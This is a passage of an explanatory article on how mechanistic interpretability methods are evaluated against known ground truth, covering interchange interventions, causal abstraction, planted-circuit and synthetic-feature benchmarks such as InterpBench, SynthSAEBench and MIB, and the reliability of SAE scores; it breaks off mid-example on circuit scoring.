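# Comparing interpretability methods on shared causal tasks: ground truth, sanity checks and statistical validation

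## What is being compared, and what would count as a correct explanation?

A neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Nobody wrote down the steps by which a language model adds two numbers or chooses a name to finish a sentence. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover those steps by identifying which parts of the network produce a given behaviour and what each part contributes. The number of methods has grown quickly, and two methods applied to the same network can identify different parts. Deciding which is right requires a standard of correctness that is independent of both.

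Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, observe that in one sense we already have all the causal facts about a network, since anyone with its weights can account for everything it does in terms of vectors and weight matrices. That account is far too detailed for a person to understand the network's behaviour from it. An explanation has to be simpler than the network and still true of it, and the hard part is testing whether it is true.

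### Changing one part of a network

Most of the networks studied are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or, in a vision model, patches of an image) and holds a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Each layer updates these vectors. Attention heads move information from one token to another, and an MLP block transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their results to a running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. All these intermediate vectors are internal states. A component is any part of the computation that a researcher can change on its own, such as an attention head, an MLP block or a connection between two of them.

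The basic experiment is the interchange intervention, which uses two inputs. The researcher runs the network on a counterfactual input and stores the internal state at some site. Then the researcher runs it on a base input, overwrites part or all of the state at that site with the stored values, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. If the output changes, the overwritten part matters to the output, and the way the output changes is a clue to what that part was carrying. The method is more often called "activation patching", although some authors also use that term for setting states to zero or adding noise to them. Unlike those two methods, copying from a second input gives the component only values that it takes on some input, so the experiment does not simply break the network with values that never occur in normal operation.

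### The carry example

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that a later section describes, illustrates the experiment with two-digit addition. The example starts from the guess that a language model might add the way children learn to. The guess becomes a high-level causal model when it is written as an explicit algorithm with named variables. This causal model has a variable for each of the four digits and one for the carry, which is 1 when the ones digits sum to at least 10 and 0 otherwise. (The paper's wording is "greater than 10", which would make 13+27 equal 30.) The last digit of the answer is the last digit of the ones sum, and the leading part is the sum of the tens digits and the carry.

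In this example, the base input is 17+25. Since 7+5=12, the carry is 1, the leading digit is 1+2+1=4, and the answer is 42. The counterfactual input is 30+47, where 0+7=7 and the carry is 0. If we run the algorithm on 17+25 but set the carry to its value for 30+47, the last digit is still 2, but the leading digit becomes 1+2+0=3, so the algorithm returns 32. This case is informative because no ordinary input has the digits of 17+25 without a carry, so the intervention separates the carry from the digits that normally determine it.

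The researcher then makes the same change in the network. Suppose someone proposes that a few coordinates of the internal state at the second number's token hold the carry. The researcher runs the network on 30+47, stores the values of those coordinates, and reruns it on 17+25 with the stored values in place. If the network outputs 32, the proposal has passed one test.

Wrong answers also help identify what the patch changed. An output of 42 means that the patch had no effect, either because the coordinates do not hold the carry or because nothing later in the network uses them. An output of 77 means that the patch brought over the entire counterfactual answer. An output of 64, which is 17+47, would suggest that the coordinates hold the second number. Whole-state patching, which copies the entire state at a site and involves no learning, is prone to the last two errors because one state usually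 holds several things at once. Much of the work in this area tries to divide a state finely enough to transfer one variable without the others.

### From one pair to a score

One pair proves little, so researchers repeat the test over many and report the share that pass. That share is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D}\mathbf{1}\Big[\,\mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow X(c)}(b)=\mathcal{N}_{\Pi\leftarrow \Pi(c)}(b)\,\Big]$$

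Here *D* is the set of test pairs, each with a base input *b* and a counterfactual input *c*. The left side of the equation in brackets is the output of the high-level causal model on *b* when its variable *X* (the carry) takes the value it has on *c*. The right side is the output of the network on *b* when the coordinates Π, where *X* is proposed to be encoded, take the values they have on *c*. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If 80 pairs out of 100 agree, IIA is 0.80. When *b* and *c* are the same input in every pair, the patch changes nothing, and IIA is just the fraction of inputs on which the algorithm and the network give the same answer.

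Some pairs are easier to pass than others. Because 17+25 and 38+46 both carry, the algorithm predicts 42 before and after the patch, so even a patch with no effect passes. An IIA therefore means little unless we know the mix of pairs used to compute it.

The underlying theory is causal abstraction. A high-level causal model is an exact abstraction of a network if every intervention on the model has the same effect as the matching intervention on the network. Geiger and colleagues show that any such abstraction consists of three operations: dropping the parts of the network that correspond to nothing in the model, grouping the remaining parts so that each group stands for one variable, and merging each group's values so that, for example, one range of activations counts as "carry = 1" and another as "carry = 0". Real networks seldom meet the definition of exact abstraction, so researchers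 measure causal faithfulness, which is how closely the effects of interventions on the explanation match those of interventions on the network.

Measuring that degree requires choosing how to compare two outputs, which interventions to try and how often, and whether to report the average or another summary, such as the worst case. IIA checks whether outputs match exactly and averages the results. Other measures compare how strongly the network prefers one answer to another, so a near miss gets partial credit. An average can hide a cluster of failures, and Geiger and colleagues allow that safety may require perfect faithfulness on some kinds of input and much less on others.

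### Right answers are not enough

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a small example to show why it is worth looking inside a network even when it already gives the same answers as the algorithm. The network computes "A and B" for two inputs that are each 0 or 1. It adds the values of its two hidden units, subtracts 1.8 and answers "true" if the result is above zero. It is right on all four possible inputs. The obvious proposal is that the first hidden unit stores A and the second stores B.

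With A=0, B=1 as the base input and A=1, B=1 as the counterfactual, copying A across should change the answer to "true". But the first unit's counterfactual value is about 0.60 and the second unit's base value is about 0.94. Since 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 is below zero, the network still answers "false", and the proposal fails despite flawless behaviour. It fails because the weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden unit holds a blend of A and B. The intervention succeeds on every pair if one rotates the hidden state back by 20 degrees, copies the first coordinate, and then restores the original angle.

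So the algorithm was right, but the proposed location was wrong. Interchange interventions always test the algorithm and the location together, along with the chosen coordinate system. Researchers call the function that supplies the new coordinates a featurizer. In the example it is a rotation, but it can be more complex.

The same paper shows that interventions can distinguish algorithms that no behavioural test could tell apart. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation. AABB is true because both pairs match, ABCD is true because neither does, and ABCC is false because only one does. One candidate algorithm works out whether each pair matches, then compares the results. Another stores the first object and does all the computation in the last step. Both give the right answer on every input. In the first layer of a network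 with 16 units per layer, the best IIA was 1.00 for the two-relations algorithm and 0.52 for the stored-object algorithm, which is about chance on a yes-or-no question. Each score is the best of three runs that trained the method with different seeds, measured on the training data. This somewhat overstates the method's performance, but not by enough to explain the gap.

A third candidate, with a variable for the left pair only, reached 0.90 in that network and 0.99 in a larger one. An algorithm with a variable for only one of the two relations and an algorithm with variables for both can both be correct, because the first is a coarser description of the same computation.

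A perfect score also does not show that the variable has been named correctly. Geiger and colleagues also examined BERT, an older language model, after fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word (such as "taxi" for "car"). At one layer they found a set of coordinates with an IIA of 1.00 for the variable "the first word implies the second". But that set split almost perfectly into a part for one word and a part for the other, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. At that layer the network was representing the two words separately and had not yet computed the relation between them. In the carry example, the corresponding mistake would be to label coordinates "carry" when they hold the two ones digits.

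### Why decoding is not enough

An easier way to look for a variable is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes an internal state and predicts some property of the text or image, here whether the sum carries. High accuracy on fresh examples shows that the information is present in the state. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is a correlation between states and labels and gives no evidence that the model uses the information for its predictions. It also notes that a probe can learn the task by itself. For example, a flexible probe can work out that 7 and 5 carry from a state that holds only those digits, even if the network never computes the carry.

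Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, give a clear example of information that can be decoded from a model's state but doesn't affect its prediction there. They fine-tuned a vision transformer to count from one to ten black shapes on a grid, which it did with 100% accuracy. They then trained probes to recover the count from the state at single tokens, and separately copied those states between images with different counts. In the final layers, a probe recovered the count from a patch containing an object more than 90% of the time, yet copying that patch's state had no effect on the prediction. Probes also recovered the count about 90% of the time by the middle layers from the classification token, an extra token that gathers information about the whole image, but copying its state had no effect until the last layers.

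Conversely, probes on the object patches in the middle layers had only weak accuracy, yet copying the state of a single object patch could flip the prediction from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1, even though that object was present in both images. A researcher who relied on probe accuracy would have missed the states that affected the prediction and chosen ones that didn't.

This result comes from one model on one artificial task, with 20 image pairs, and a patch that has no effect needs careful interpretation. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still writing new information into the classification token in the middle layers, which would drown out whatever a researcher had copied there. The state would then be unfinished rather than useless to the network. Still, one clear counterexample is enough to show that a network does not necessarily use the information a probe can find in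 it. Geiger and colleagues also state, on theoretical grounds, that successful probing does not guarantee a causal role. A probe can still suggest a location to test, because an interchange intervention can be applied to the directions the probe relies on, as to any other coordinates.

### Two tasks and the methods that attempt them

Researchers compare methods on one of two tasks. One is to find the circuit, the subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, the researcher again uses a pair of inputs, leaving the circuit running on 17+25 and giving everything outside it the values from 30+47. If the circuit is right, the answer should barely change from 42, because only parts that don't matter to the behaviour have been altered. Finding a circuit doesn't require explaining what its parts mean.

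The other task is to find where the network holds a named variable, such as the carry. A method has to return a site, a featurizer and a choice of features at that site, and its answer is scored with IIA or a similar metric. The site can depend on the input, because the position of the relevant token changes with the wording of the question.

Exact activation patching is the most direct way to find circuits. It performs one interchange intervention for each component or connection and ranks them by how much the output changes. Running a large model separately for every connection is impractical.

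Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the same quantities. It multiplies the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a component's value changes, by the difference between the component's base and counterfactual values. This takes only a few passes through the network to cover every connection, but it assumes that the network responds linearly. Later variants reduce the resulting error by taking gradients at several points between the two inputs.

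Learned pruning masks assign each connection a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts all the values together to preserve the network's behaviour, with a penalty for each connection kept, so that as few as possible remain. The connections with high final values form the circuit. Both kinds of patching score connections one at a time and may misjudge the effect of removing many at once, whereas training a mask at least optimises them jointly.

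The families of methods for locating variables differ mainly in how much information about the variable they use. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the states from many inputs vary most. It uses no labels or other information about what a carry is, so whether it finds a useful direction is partly luck.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also trains without labels. It rewrites each state as a sum of a few features, drawn from a dictionary with many more features than the state has dimensions, in the hope that each feature will represent one recognisable thing. In practice the reconstruction is never perfect, so patching through an SAE introduces a small error.

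Neither of those identifies which features correspond to the carry. A learned mask does this by selecting features so that patching them produces the outputs that the high-level causal model predicts. The features can be principal components, SAE features or the plain coordinates of the state, so the mask is a convenient way to compare them. Mueller and colleagues use a version called desiderata-based masking.

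Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced with the examples above, learns the coordinates. It leaves the network unchanged and adjusts a rotation of the state by gradient descent until swapping a chosen subspace has the predicted effect. In the "A and B" network, it would have to find the 20-degree rotation. Probes also learn from labels, but they are trained to predict a variable, whereas DAS is trained on the same kind of intervention later used to evaluate it, so it can to some extent create effects as well as find them.

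### Why the inventors' own evaluations did not settle it

For a long time, the main evidence for a method came from the paper that introduced it. Mueller and colleagues say that new methods are often compared with old ones in ad hoc ways, and that papers on circuit discovery tend to use only one or two tasks and one or two models. Such tests are enough to show that a method can work, but they give little evidence of whether it works better than a rival that someone else tried on another model.

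In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers grade SAEs on reconstruction error and sparsity, circuits on how much of the behaviour they recover, and steering vectors (directions added to a model's state to push its output a certain way) on how far behaviour shifts, although people use all three to steer models. These measures have no common scale. The survey also finds that researchers often pick favourable examples and leave out failures, that many skip simple baselines such as random activations or single neurons, and that results can change a lot with settings that shouldn't matter. This need not reflect bad faith, since people who invent a method naturally test it on the problem they built it for.

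Using the same names for a task and a metric does not solve this problem. In one of the field's most studied tasks, a model finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is Mary. What a circuit for this task has to do depends on the counterfactual input. Mueller and colleagues observe that if the researcher replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right person over a random name, which is different from producing the right name. "Faithfulness" is also ambiguous, because some researchers use it for how well a circuit performs the task and others for how closely it imitates the full model, including the parts that make the model worse. Two papers could each report a faithfulness of 0.9 for this task and have measured different things on different input pairs.

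## Where does the known correct answer come from?

To mark a method's answer right or wrong, researchers need a network whose workings are already known. Language models trained in the usual way don't come with a known answer, so researchers have supplied one in four ways: writing a program directly into a network's weights, training a network to follow a circuit they chose, generating artificial internal states from features they invented, or proposing an algorithm for an ordinary language model and testing it. Writing the program into the weights makes the answer certain but produces a network that looks little like a language model, while an algorithm proposed for a real language model may be wrong.

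### Programs compiled into weights

Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, is a compiler that turns programs written in RASP into transformers. RASP is a small language whose operations match what attention heads and MLP blocks can compute. For example, one program returns, at each position, the fraction of the tokens so far that are the letter x. It marks each x and then averages the marks. The compiler assigns each of these steps to a particular component, so the circuit is known from the start.

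Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are exactly zero, and that it uses only a small part of its internal state. It also has no superposition, the overlap that arises when a network represents more features than its states have dimensions. A method could do well on such a network just by detecting which weights aren't zero. Compiled networks are useful for finding bugs in a method, because we can be certain when its answer is wrong. But they are so unusual that we can't safely assume a method's success or failure on them will carry over to trained networks.

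### Training a network to follow a circuit

InterpBench aims to put known circuits into networks with ordinary-looking weights. Gupta and colleagues take a compiled model as the high-level causal model and train a new transformer to reproduce both its internal computation and its outputs. Before training, they match each component of the compiled model to one in the same layer of the new transformer. The new transformer has more attention heads than the program needs, so some of its components have no counterpart and lie outside the circuit.

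Training then repeats three steps, each on a base input and a counterfactual input:

1. Pick a component of the compiled program and perform the same interchange intervention on it in both models. The new network must give the output that the program gives. If the program's answer changes, the network's answer must change in the same way.
2. Pick a component outside the circuit and copy in its counterfactual value. The network must still give the correct answer for the base input.
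3. Run the network on the base input without any intervention. It must give the correct answer.

In the notation of the IIA formula, the losses for the three steps are

$$\ell\big(\mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow X(c)}(b),\,\mathcal{N}_{\Pi\leftarrow\Pi(c)}(b)\big),\qquad \ell\big(y_b,\,\mathcal{N}_{U\leftarrow U(c)}(b)\big),\qquad \ell\big(y_b,\,\mathcal{N}(b)\big)$$

where Π is now the set of components matched to the variable *X*, *U* is a component outside the circuit, *y*<sub>b</sub> is the correct answer for the base input, and ℓ measures the difference between two outputs.

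Steps 1 and 3 make up an older procedure, interchange intervention training. Gupta and colleagues call their version strict interchange intervention training because it adds step 2. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and only one of the network's three components is supposed to compute it. Without step 2, training can produce a network that passes every test on that component even though the other two also affect the answer. When Gupta and colleagues trained models both ways, components outside the circuit often changed the output of the models trained without step 2.

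The collection has 86 models, 85 of which implement compiled programs, such as removing repeated tokens or flagging spam by keyword. The other performs indirect object identification (the task with Mary and John) using a simplified version of a circuit researchers proposed for GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. All the models are tiny. The indirect object model has six layers with four heads each and 64-dimensional internal states.

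To get the 16 main models to use their planted circuits, Gupta and colleagues trained them until they passed every intervention test on held-out data, with interventions both inside and outside the circuit. In a further check, copying a counterfactual value into one component outside the circuit changed the output at most 9% of the time, and for almost all such components it never did. In 11 of the 16 models, the same operation on a typical circuit component changed the output every time.

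The circuits hold up less well under other kinds of intervention. In one model, setting a typical component outside the circuit to zero changed the answer 75% of the time. When all the outside components were replaced at once with their average values, accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. On one numerical task it fell to zero, largely because an error of 0.05 counted as wrong; with a tolerance of 0.25, accuracy was 84%. Gupta and colleagues concede that the zeroing results may mean the circuits "are not entirely true", but note that such interventions can also push a network into states it never normally enters. The known circuits are therefore reliable answers for the interventions used in training, which mostly copy one component at a time, and less reliable for others. For the 69 models they added later, Gupta and colleagues changed step 2 to copy a random half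 of the outside components together, so that the components left alone could not learn to act as backups.

### What InterpBench has shown about methods

On the 16 main models, Gupta and colleagues measured how well each method separated true connections from false ones. ACDC, which tests connections by intervention and removes those that matter little, beat a method that learns a mask over components (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison on a handful of tasks, some of which used circuits found by hand as the correct answer, had not shown which of the two was better. Attribution patching came last, but a refined version that takes gradients at several points did not differ significantly from ACDC (p ≈ 0.10). Gupta and colleagues conclude that this version is as good as ACDC on these tasks. That conclusion is too strong, because a test on only 16 models could miss a real difference.

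Researchers still use these models, and MIB also has a planted-circuit column. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) used the 16 main models and the indirect object model to test CircuitLasso, which does not intervene on the model. It records the components' activations on many inputs, predicts each component from earlier ones with a sparse linear regression, and keeps the connections that the regression selects. They counted an error for each connection that would have to be added or removed to match the true circuit. CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 errors, against 2.98 for refined attribution patching and 3.61 for the plain version, and took about a third as long as the refined version. They call the results comparable but do not claim statistical equivalence.

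Yin and colleagues also split the errors on the 16 compiled-program models by type:

| Method | Missed connections per model | Spurious connections per model | Share of errors that are missed connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso (linear) | 1.90 | 0.44 | 81% |
| Refined attribution patching | 1.65 | 0.54 | 75% |
| Plain attribution patching | 2.23 | 0.85 | 72% |

The small size of the circuits makes these numbers look better than they are. Nine of the 16 circuits have only two connections, and the average is 3.3. Proposing an empty circuit every time would therefore produce 3.3 errors per model, all missed connections. Plain attribution patching made 3.1. Even the refined version found only about half of the true connections in an average model. On a program that detects whether a sequence of numbers is rising or falling, all three methods missed all three true connections and proposed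 two false ones. The split between missed and false connections depends on each method's cutoff, since a looser cutoff misses fewer true connections but proposes more false ones.

CircuitLasso may have done well partly because of how InterpBench's models are built. Gupta and colleagues say that the strictness step makes components outside the circuit constant on the task's inputs. If so, these networks contain few unused signals, like the unused counts in Huang and Chang's image patches, that could mislead a method based on correlations.

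### Known features without a network

InterpBench can't test SAEs properly because its models have too few features for superposition to arise. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) defines the features first and then, without using a network, generates the internal states that an SAE has to decompose.

SynthSAEBench-16k, the benchmark's standard dataset, has 16,384 features, each a fixed random direction in 768-dimensional space. To produce one state, a generator selects the active features, gives each a strength, and adds up their directions multiplied by those strengths, plus a constant. About 34 features are active at a time. Their frequencies vary roughly as word frequencies do in text, with some features active up to 40% of the time and others very rarely. Weak random correlations make some features more likely to occur together. Of the features, 10,880 form 128 trees, in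 which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of a parent can be active at a time. For example, "golden retriever" requires "dog" and rules out "poodle".

Because the true features are known, two scores can measure recovery directly. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) asks whether the SAE has learned the right directions. It pairs SAE features with true features one to one, in the way that gives the best total match, and averages the absolute cosine similarity of each pair:

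$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\left|\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\right|$$

Here *L* is the number of SAE features, *N* the number of true features, *M* the pairing, **w**<sub>j</sub> an SAE feature's direction and **d**<sub>i</sub> a true one, both of length 1. The other score, F1, concerns timing. It treats each SAE feature as a detector for the true feature closest to it and combines precision (how often the true feature is active when the detector fires) with recall (how often the detector fires when the true feature is active):

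$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The best SAE design, the Matryoshka SAE, which must also reconstruct the state from small subsets of its features, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Ordinary probes trained with labels reached 0.97 on the same data, so the data contained the information needed for a higher score.

The most instructive failure was the Matching Pursuit SAE. Most SAEs compute all their feature strengths in one step, but a Matching Pursuit SAE picks the feature that best fits the state, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what remains. This gave the best reconstruction of any design but poor MCC and F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions to change how much the true features overlapped. As overlap grew, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the states better while their MCC and F1 fell, and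 the other designs reconstructed the states less well. The step-by-step search probably uses accidental overlaps between directions to fit the state without finding the features that produced it. A researcher would have seen only the improved reconstruction on a language model, because MCC and F1 can't be computed when the true features are unknown.

SynthSAEBench can thus show whether an SAE finds the kind of features it was designed to find, but not whether language models have such features. It also can't show what any feature causes, because there is no network that uses the features.

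### Do common SAE scores track true quality?

Researchers usually compare SAEs on SAEBench, a suite of tests on real language models, where nobody knows the true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of its scores. *Sparse probing* measures how well a probe that reads only a few SAE features can predict a property of a text, such as its language. A newer version, *sae-probes*, does the same on 113 datasets instead of 5. *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a probe that has learned to confuse, say, profession with gender, and measures how much of the confusion disappears when the SAE features most tied to gender are switched off. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) checks whether switching off the features that matter to one class harms the probe for that class more than the probes for other classes. *Autointerp* measures how well a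 language model's description of a feature predicts when the feature is active. *RAVEL* tests whether changing SAE features can alter one fact about, say, a city without altering others.

To compare scores with the ground truth, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench-16k, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and built synthetic versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Autointerp and RAVEL need real text or a real model, so they can't be checked this way. Chanin also measured repeatability by scoring one fixed SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with five seeds. The seeds affected only the evaluation, so any spread in the scores is noise. Finally, Chanin followed four SAEs through training, reasoning that a good score should rise as an SAE learns. The number after SCR or TPP is how many SAE features the test switches off, usually 10.

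| Score | Spread over five evaluation seeds (standard deviation ÷ mean) | Rank correlation with MCC | During training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, both versions | 0.2–1.2% | +0.48 to +0.87 | rises |
| SCR, 10 | 4.4% | +0.65 | falls for 2 of 4 SAEs |
| SCR, 500 | 6.2% | −0.64 | falls |
| TPP, 10 | 39% | −0.03 | rises |
| TPP, 500 | 2.8% | +0.60 | falls |
| Autointerp | 0.5% | no test possible | rises |
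| RAVEL (disentanglement) | 0.2% | no test possible | rises |

Chanin recommends dropping both SCR and TPP. At its usual setting, SCR ranked an SAE that Chanin had built to be perfect below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP at its usual setting was unrelated to how well the SAE had learned its features. It did correlate with MCC, at +0.42, when the test used features that the SAE was too small to represent, but there should have been no relation in that case.

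Sparse probing does better, but Chanin counts a score as valid if it tracks either MCC or F1, and sparse probing tracks F1 much less consistently than MCC. It also has a ceiling effect. In one version of the test, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The correlations may also depend on the synthetic data. When Chanin changed how often features were active or how much their strengths varied, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. But each of those correlations comes from only five trained SAEs, and swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking of five lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9.

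The repeatability figures translate into a rule for comparing two SAEs scored once each. If *s* is the standard deviation over the five evaluation seeds, the difference has to exceed

$$|\Delta|^*=t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2}\approx 3.93\,s$$

to count as real at the 95% level. For sae-probes the threshold is under 0.01. For TPP with 50 features switched off, it is 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094.

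Even a repeatable score may be unable to separate similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three training seeds each and divided the variation in each score among the variant, the training seed and the point in training. The variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only 7 of 34 scores. Pure noise would reach that 20% level less than once in a thousand times. Four of the seven scores measured reconstruction or how many SAE features were in use, and the others were two settings of sae-probes and RAVEL's disentanglement score. On nine of the 34 scores, a different variant came first for each training seed. If the winners were random, this would happen 38% of the time, or on about 13 scores.

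Reconstruction error was among the steadiest scores, but Matching Pursuit SAEs improve it without learning the right features. A precise score therefore doesn't necessarily show whether a model has learned the right features.

An SAE has an encoder, which reads feature strengths from a state, and a decoder, which turns them back into a state. In another check, Chanin shuffled the decoder of a trained SAE so that every feature wrote the wrong direction. Any intervention through that SAE would go wrong, and RAVEL's score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. The scores for sparse probing and autointerp stayed at 0.86 and 0.79 because they use only the encoder, so they can't support a claim about what a feature does to the model.

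### A hypothesis about a natural model

For a real language model, the answer treated as correct is usually a conclusion from earlier research. Before InterpBench, researchers often graded circuit-finding methods against the indirect object circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues found by hand in GPT-2 small. Gupta and colleagues tested that circuit on 10,000 sentences by copying a counterfactual value into one component at a time. This changed the output 2.8% of the time on average for components in the circuit and 0.9% for those outside it, but some components outside the circuit had more effect than some inside it. The first MLP block changed the output 99.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues had not studied this block, and the original evaluation of ACDC treated it as outside the circuit, so reporting it would have lowered a method's score.

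The circuit may still be correct, because small effects are expected if several components do the same job and can compensate for each other. But these effects mean that when a method disagrees with the answer key, the key may be wrong.

If a method gets low interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) when testing a high-level causal model proposed for a natural network, the method may have looked in the wrong place, or the network may not use the proposed variable at all. Comparing methods on the same hypothesis and the same input pairs removes some of this doubt. If one method reaches 0.95 and another reaches 0.60, a false hypothesis probably doesn't explain the lower score, unless the higher-scoring method created the effect it found. If every method scores 0.60, we can't tell whether a better method could score higher.

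### Are planted answers too clean?

Comparison with GPT-2 supports the objection that planted circuits are unlike those in natural models. Changing one circuit component changes the answer every time in most InterpBench models, but hardly ever in GPT-2. A natural model also uses the same components for many tasks, while each InterpBench model performs only one.

Gupta and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that their InterpBench models are nonetheless realistic. In the one case they measured, the InterpBench model's weight distribution was far closer to a normally trained network's than that of Tracr's compiled model. They also removed the components that ACDC rejected at various cutoffs and compared how accuracy changed. Across five cases, these changes had a correlation with those in normally trained networks of 0.80 for InterpBench models and 0.57 for compiled ones. The results show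 that InterpBench models are more natural than Tracr's, but this is weak evidence of realism because Tracr's models are not very natural.

Gupta and colleagues, like Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, argue that this matters less than it seems, because a method that fails in an easy setting is unlikely to succeed in a hard one. That holds only if the artificial setting is easier in every way that affects the method, and there is reason to doubt that either benchmark is. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfection. Plain attribution patching relies on gradients, so it may have ranked last partly because of how the models were made. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the features in SynthSAEBench-16k overlap more than trillions of features would in a modern language model, so an SAE that fails there might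 do better on a real model.

SynthSAEBench at least has adjustable settings, so it is possible to check whether its results depend on them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the overlap, the correlations, the depth of the trees and how often features were active. Matryoshka SAEs still generally recovered the true features best, and Matching Pursuit SAEs still reconstructed best.

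## How are methods that find circuits compared?

A circuit-finding method usually scores every connection in a network by how much it matters, and the highest-scoring connections form the circuit. Mueller and colleagues built MIB so that researchers could run these methods on the same networks, tasks and input pairs and grade the circuits with the same formulas. MIB has one track for circuits and another for locating variables, and the two tracks share most of their tasks and models.

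### Tasks, models and input pairs

The circuit track uses four tasks. Researchers had already studied two of them heavily: indirect object identification (the sentences about Mary and John) and arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits. The other two are multiple-choice questions that contain their own answer, such as asking what colour a box is after stating that it is brown, and ARC, a set of grade-school science questions with an easy part and a challenge part. Mueller and colleagues chose these two because few or no researchers had looked at how models do them. If a field keeps testing on the same sentences, it may end up with methods that work only on those sentences.

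MIB uses four ordinary language models, all from 2024 or earlier: GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). A fifth, tiny model has a circuit for indirect object identification planted in it using InterpBench's training procedure. MIB excludes tasks that a model performs badly, so 11 model-task pairs remain for the four ordinary models.

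Every base input is paired with a fixed counterfactual input, so all methods are compared on the same problem. In the Mary and John sentence, the counterfactual has a third person, say Bob, giving the apple, so that neither Mary nor John is the obvious answer. In arithmetic, it uses different numbers. In the multiple-choice tasks, it moves the correct answer or relabels the choices.

Researchers can download the training, validation and public test data. A private test set is available only through an online leaderboard, where they upload their circuits or scores. For indirect object identification, the private set contains names and objects that never occur in the public data, which penalises a method tuned to particular names. Most test sets have about 600 to 1,200 examples, but those for the simple multiple-choice task have only 50 each, so a few questions can noticeably change a score.

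### Scoring one circuit

MIB tests a circuit by giving everything outside it the counterfactual values. Researchers call any such replacement of a part of the network an ablation, whether the new value comes from another input, an average or simply zero. MIB then measures *m*, the gap between the model's logits (the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens) for the correct answer and for the answer that fits the counterfactual. The circuit's faithfulness is

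$$f(\mathcal{C})=\frac{m(\mathcal{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N})-m(\varnothing)}$$

where 𝒞 is the circuit, 𝒩 the full network and ∅ the empty circuit, in which every component has its counterfactual value. Suppose that the full model, given 17+25, puts 42 six points above 77, and that the empty circuit puts it six points below. If the circuit puts 42 three points above 77, its faithfulness is (3+6)/(6+6) = 0.75.

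Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some components work against the correct answer. For example, one group of attention heads in GPT-2 lowers the score of the correct name. A circuit without these components favors the correct answer more strongly than the full model does. Whether that is good or bad depends on whether "faithful" means doing the task well or imitating the full model, and Mueller and colleagues score the two separately.

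They also need a measure of size that works for methods that select whole components, methods that select connections and methods that select single dimensions of a component's output. They use a weighted count of connections:

$$|\mathcal{C}|=\sum_{(u,v)\in\mathcal{C}}\frac{|N_u\cap N_{\mathcal{C}}|}{|N_u|}$$

Here (*u*, *v*) is a connection from component *u* to component *v*, *N*<sub>u</sub> is the set of dimensions in *u*'s output, and *N*<sub>𝒞</sub> is the set of dimensions that the circuit keeps. Keeping an entire attention head with 100 outgoing connections adds 100 to the total, and keeping a quarter of its dimensions adds 25. Dividing the total by the number of connections in the network gives the circuit's relative size, *k*.

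### From one circuit to a method

A method that assigns scores can produce a circuit of any size, and a comparison shouldn't depend on where someone set the cutoff. MIB therefore builds circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and draws a curve of faithfulness against size. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and zero is best:

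$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1\left|1-f(\mathcal{C}_k)\right|dk$$

The trapezoidal rule approximates both areas by joining neighbouring points with straight lines. Take a method tested at only three sizes, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, with faithfulness 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0:

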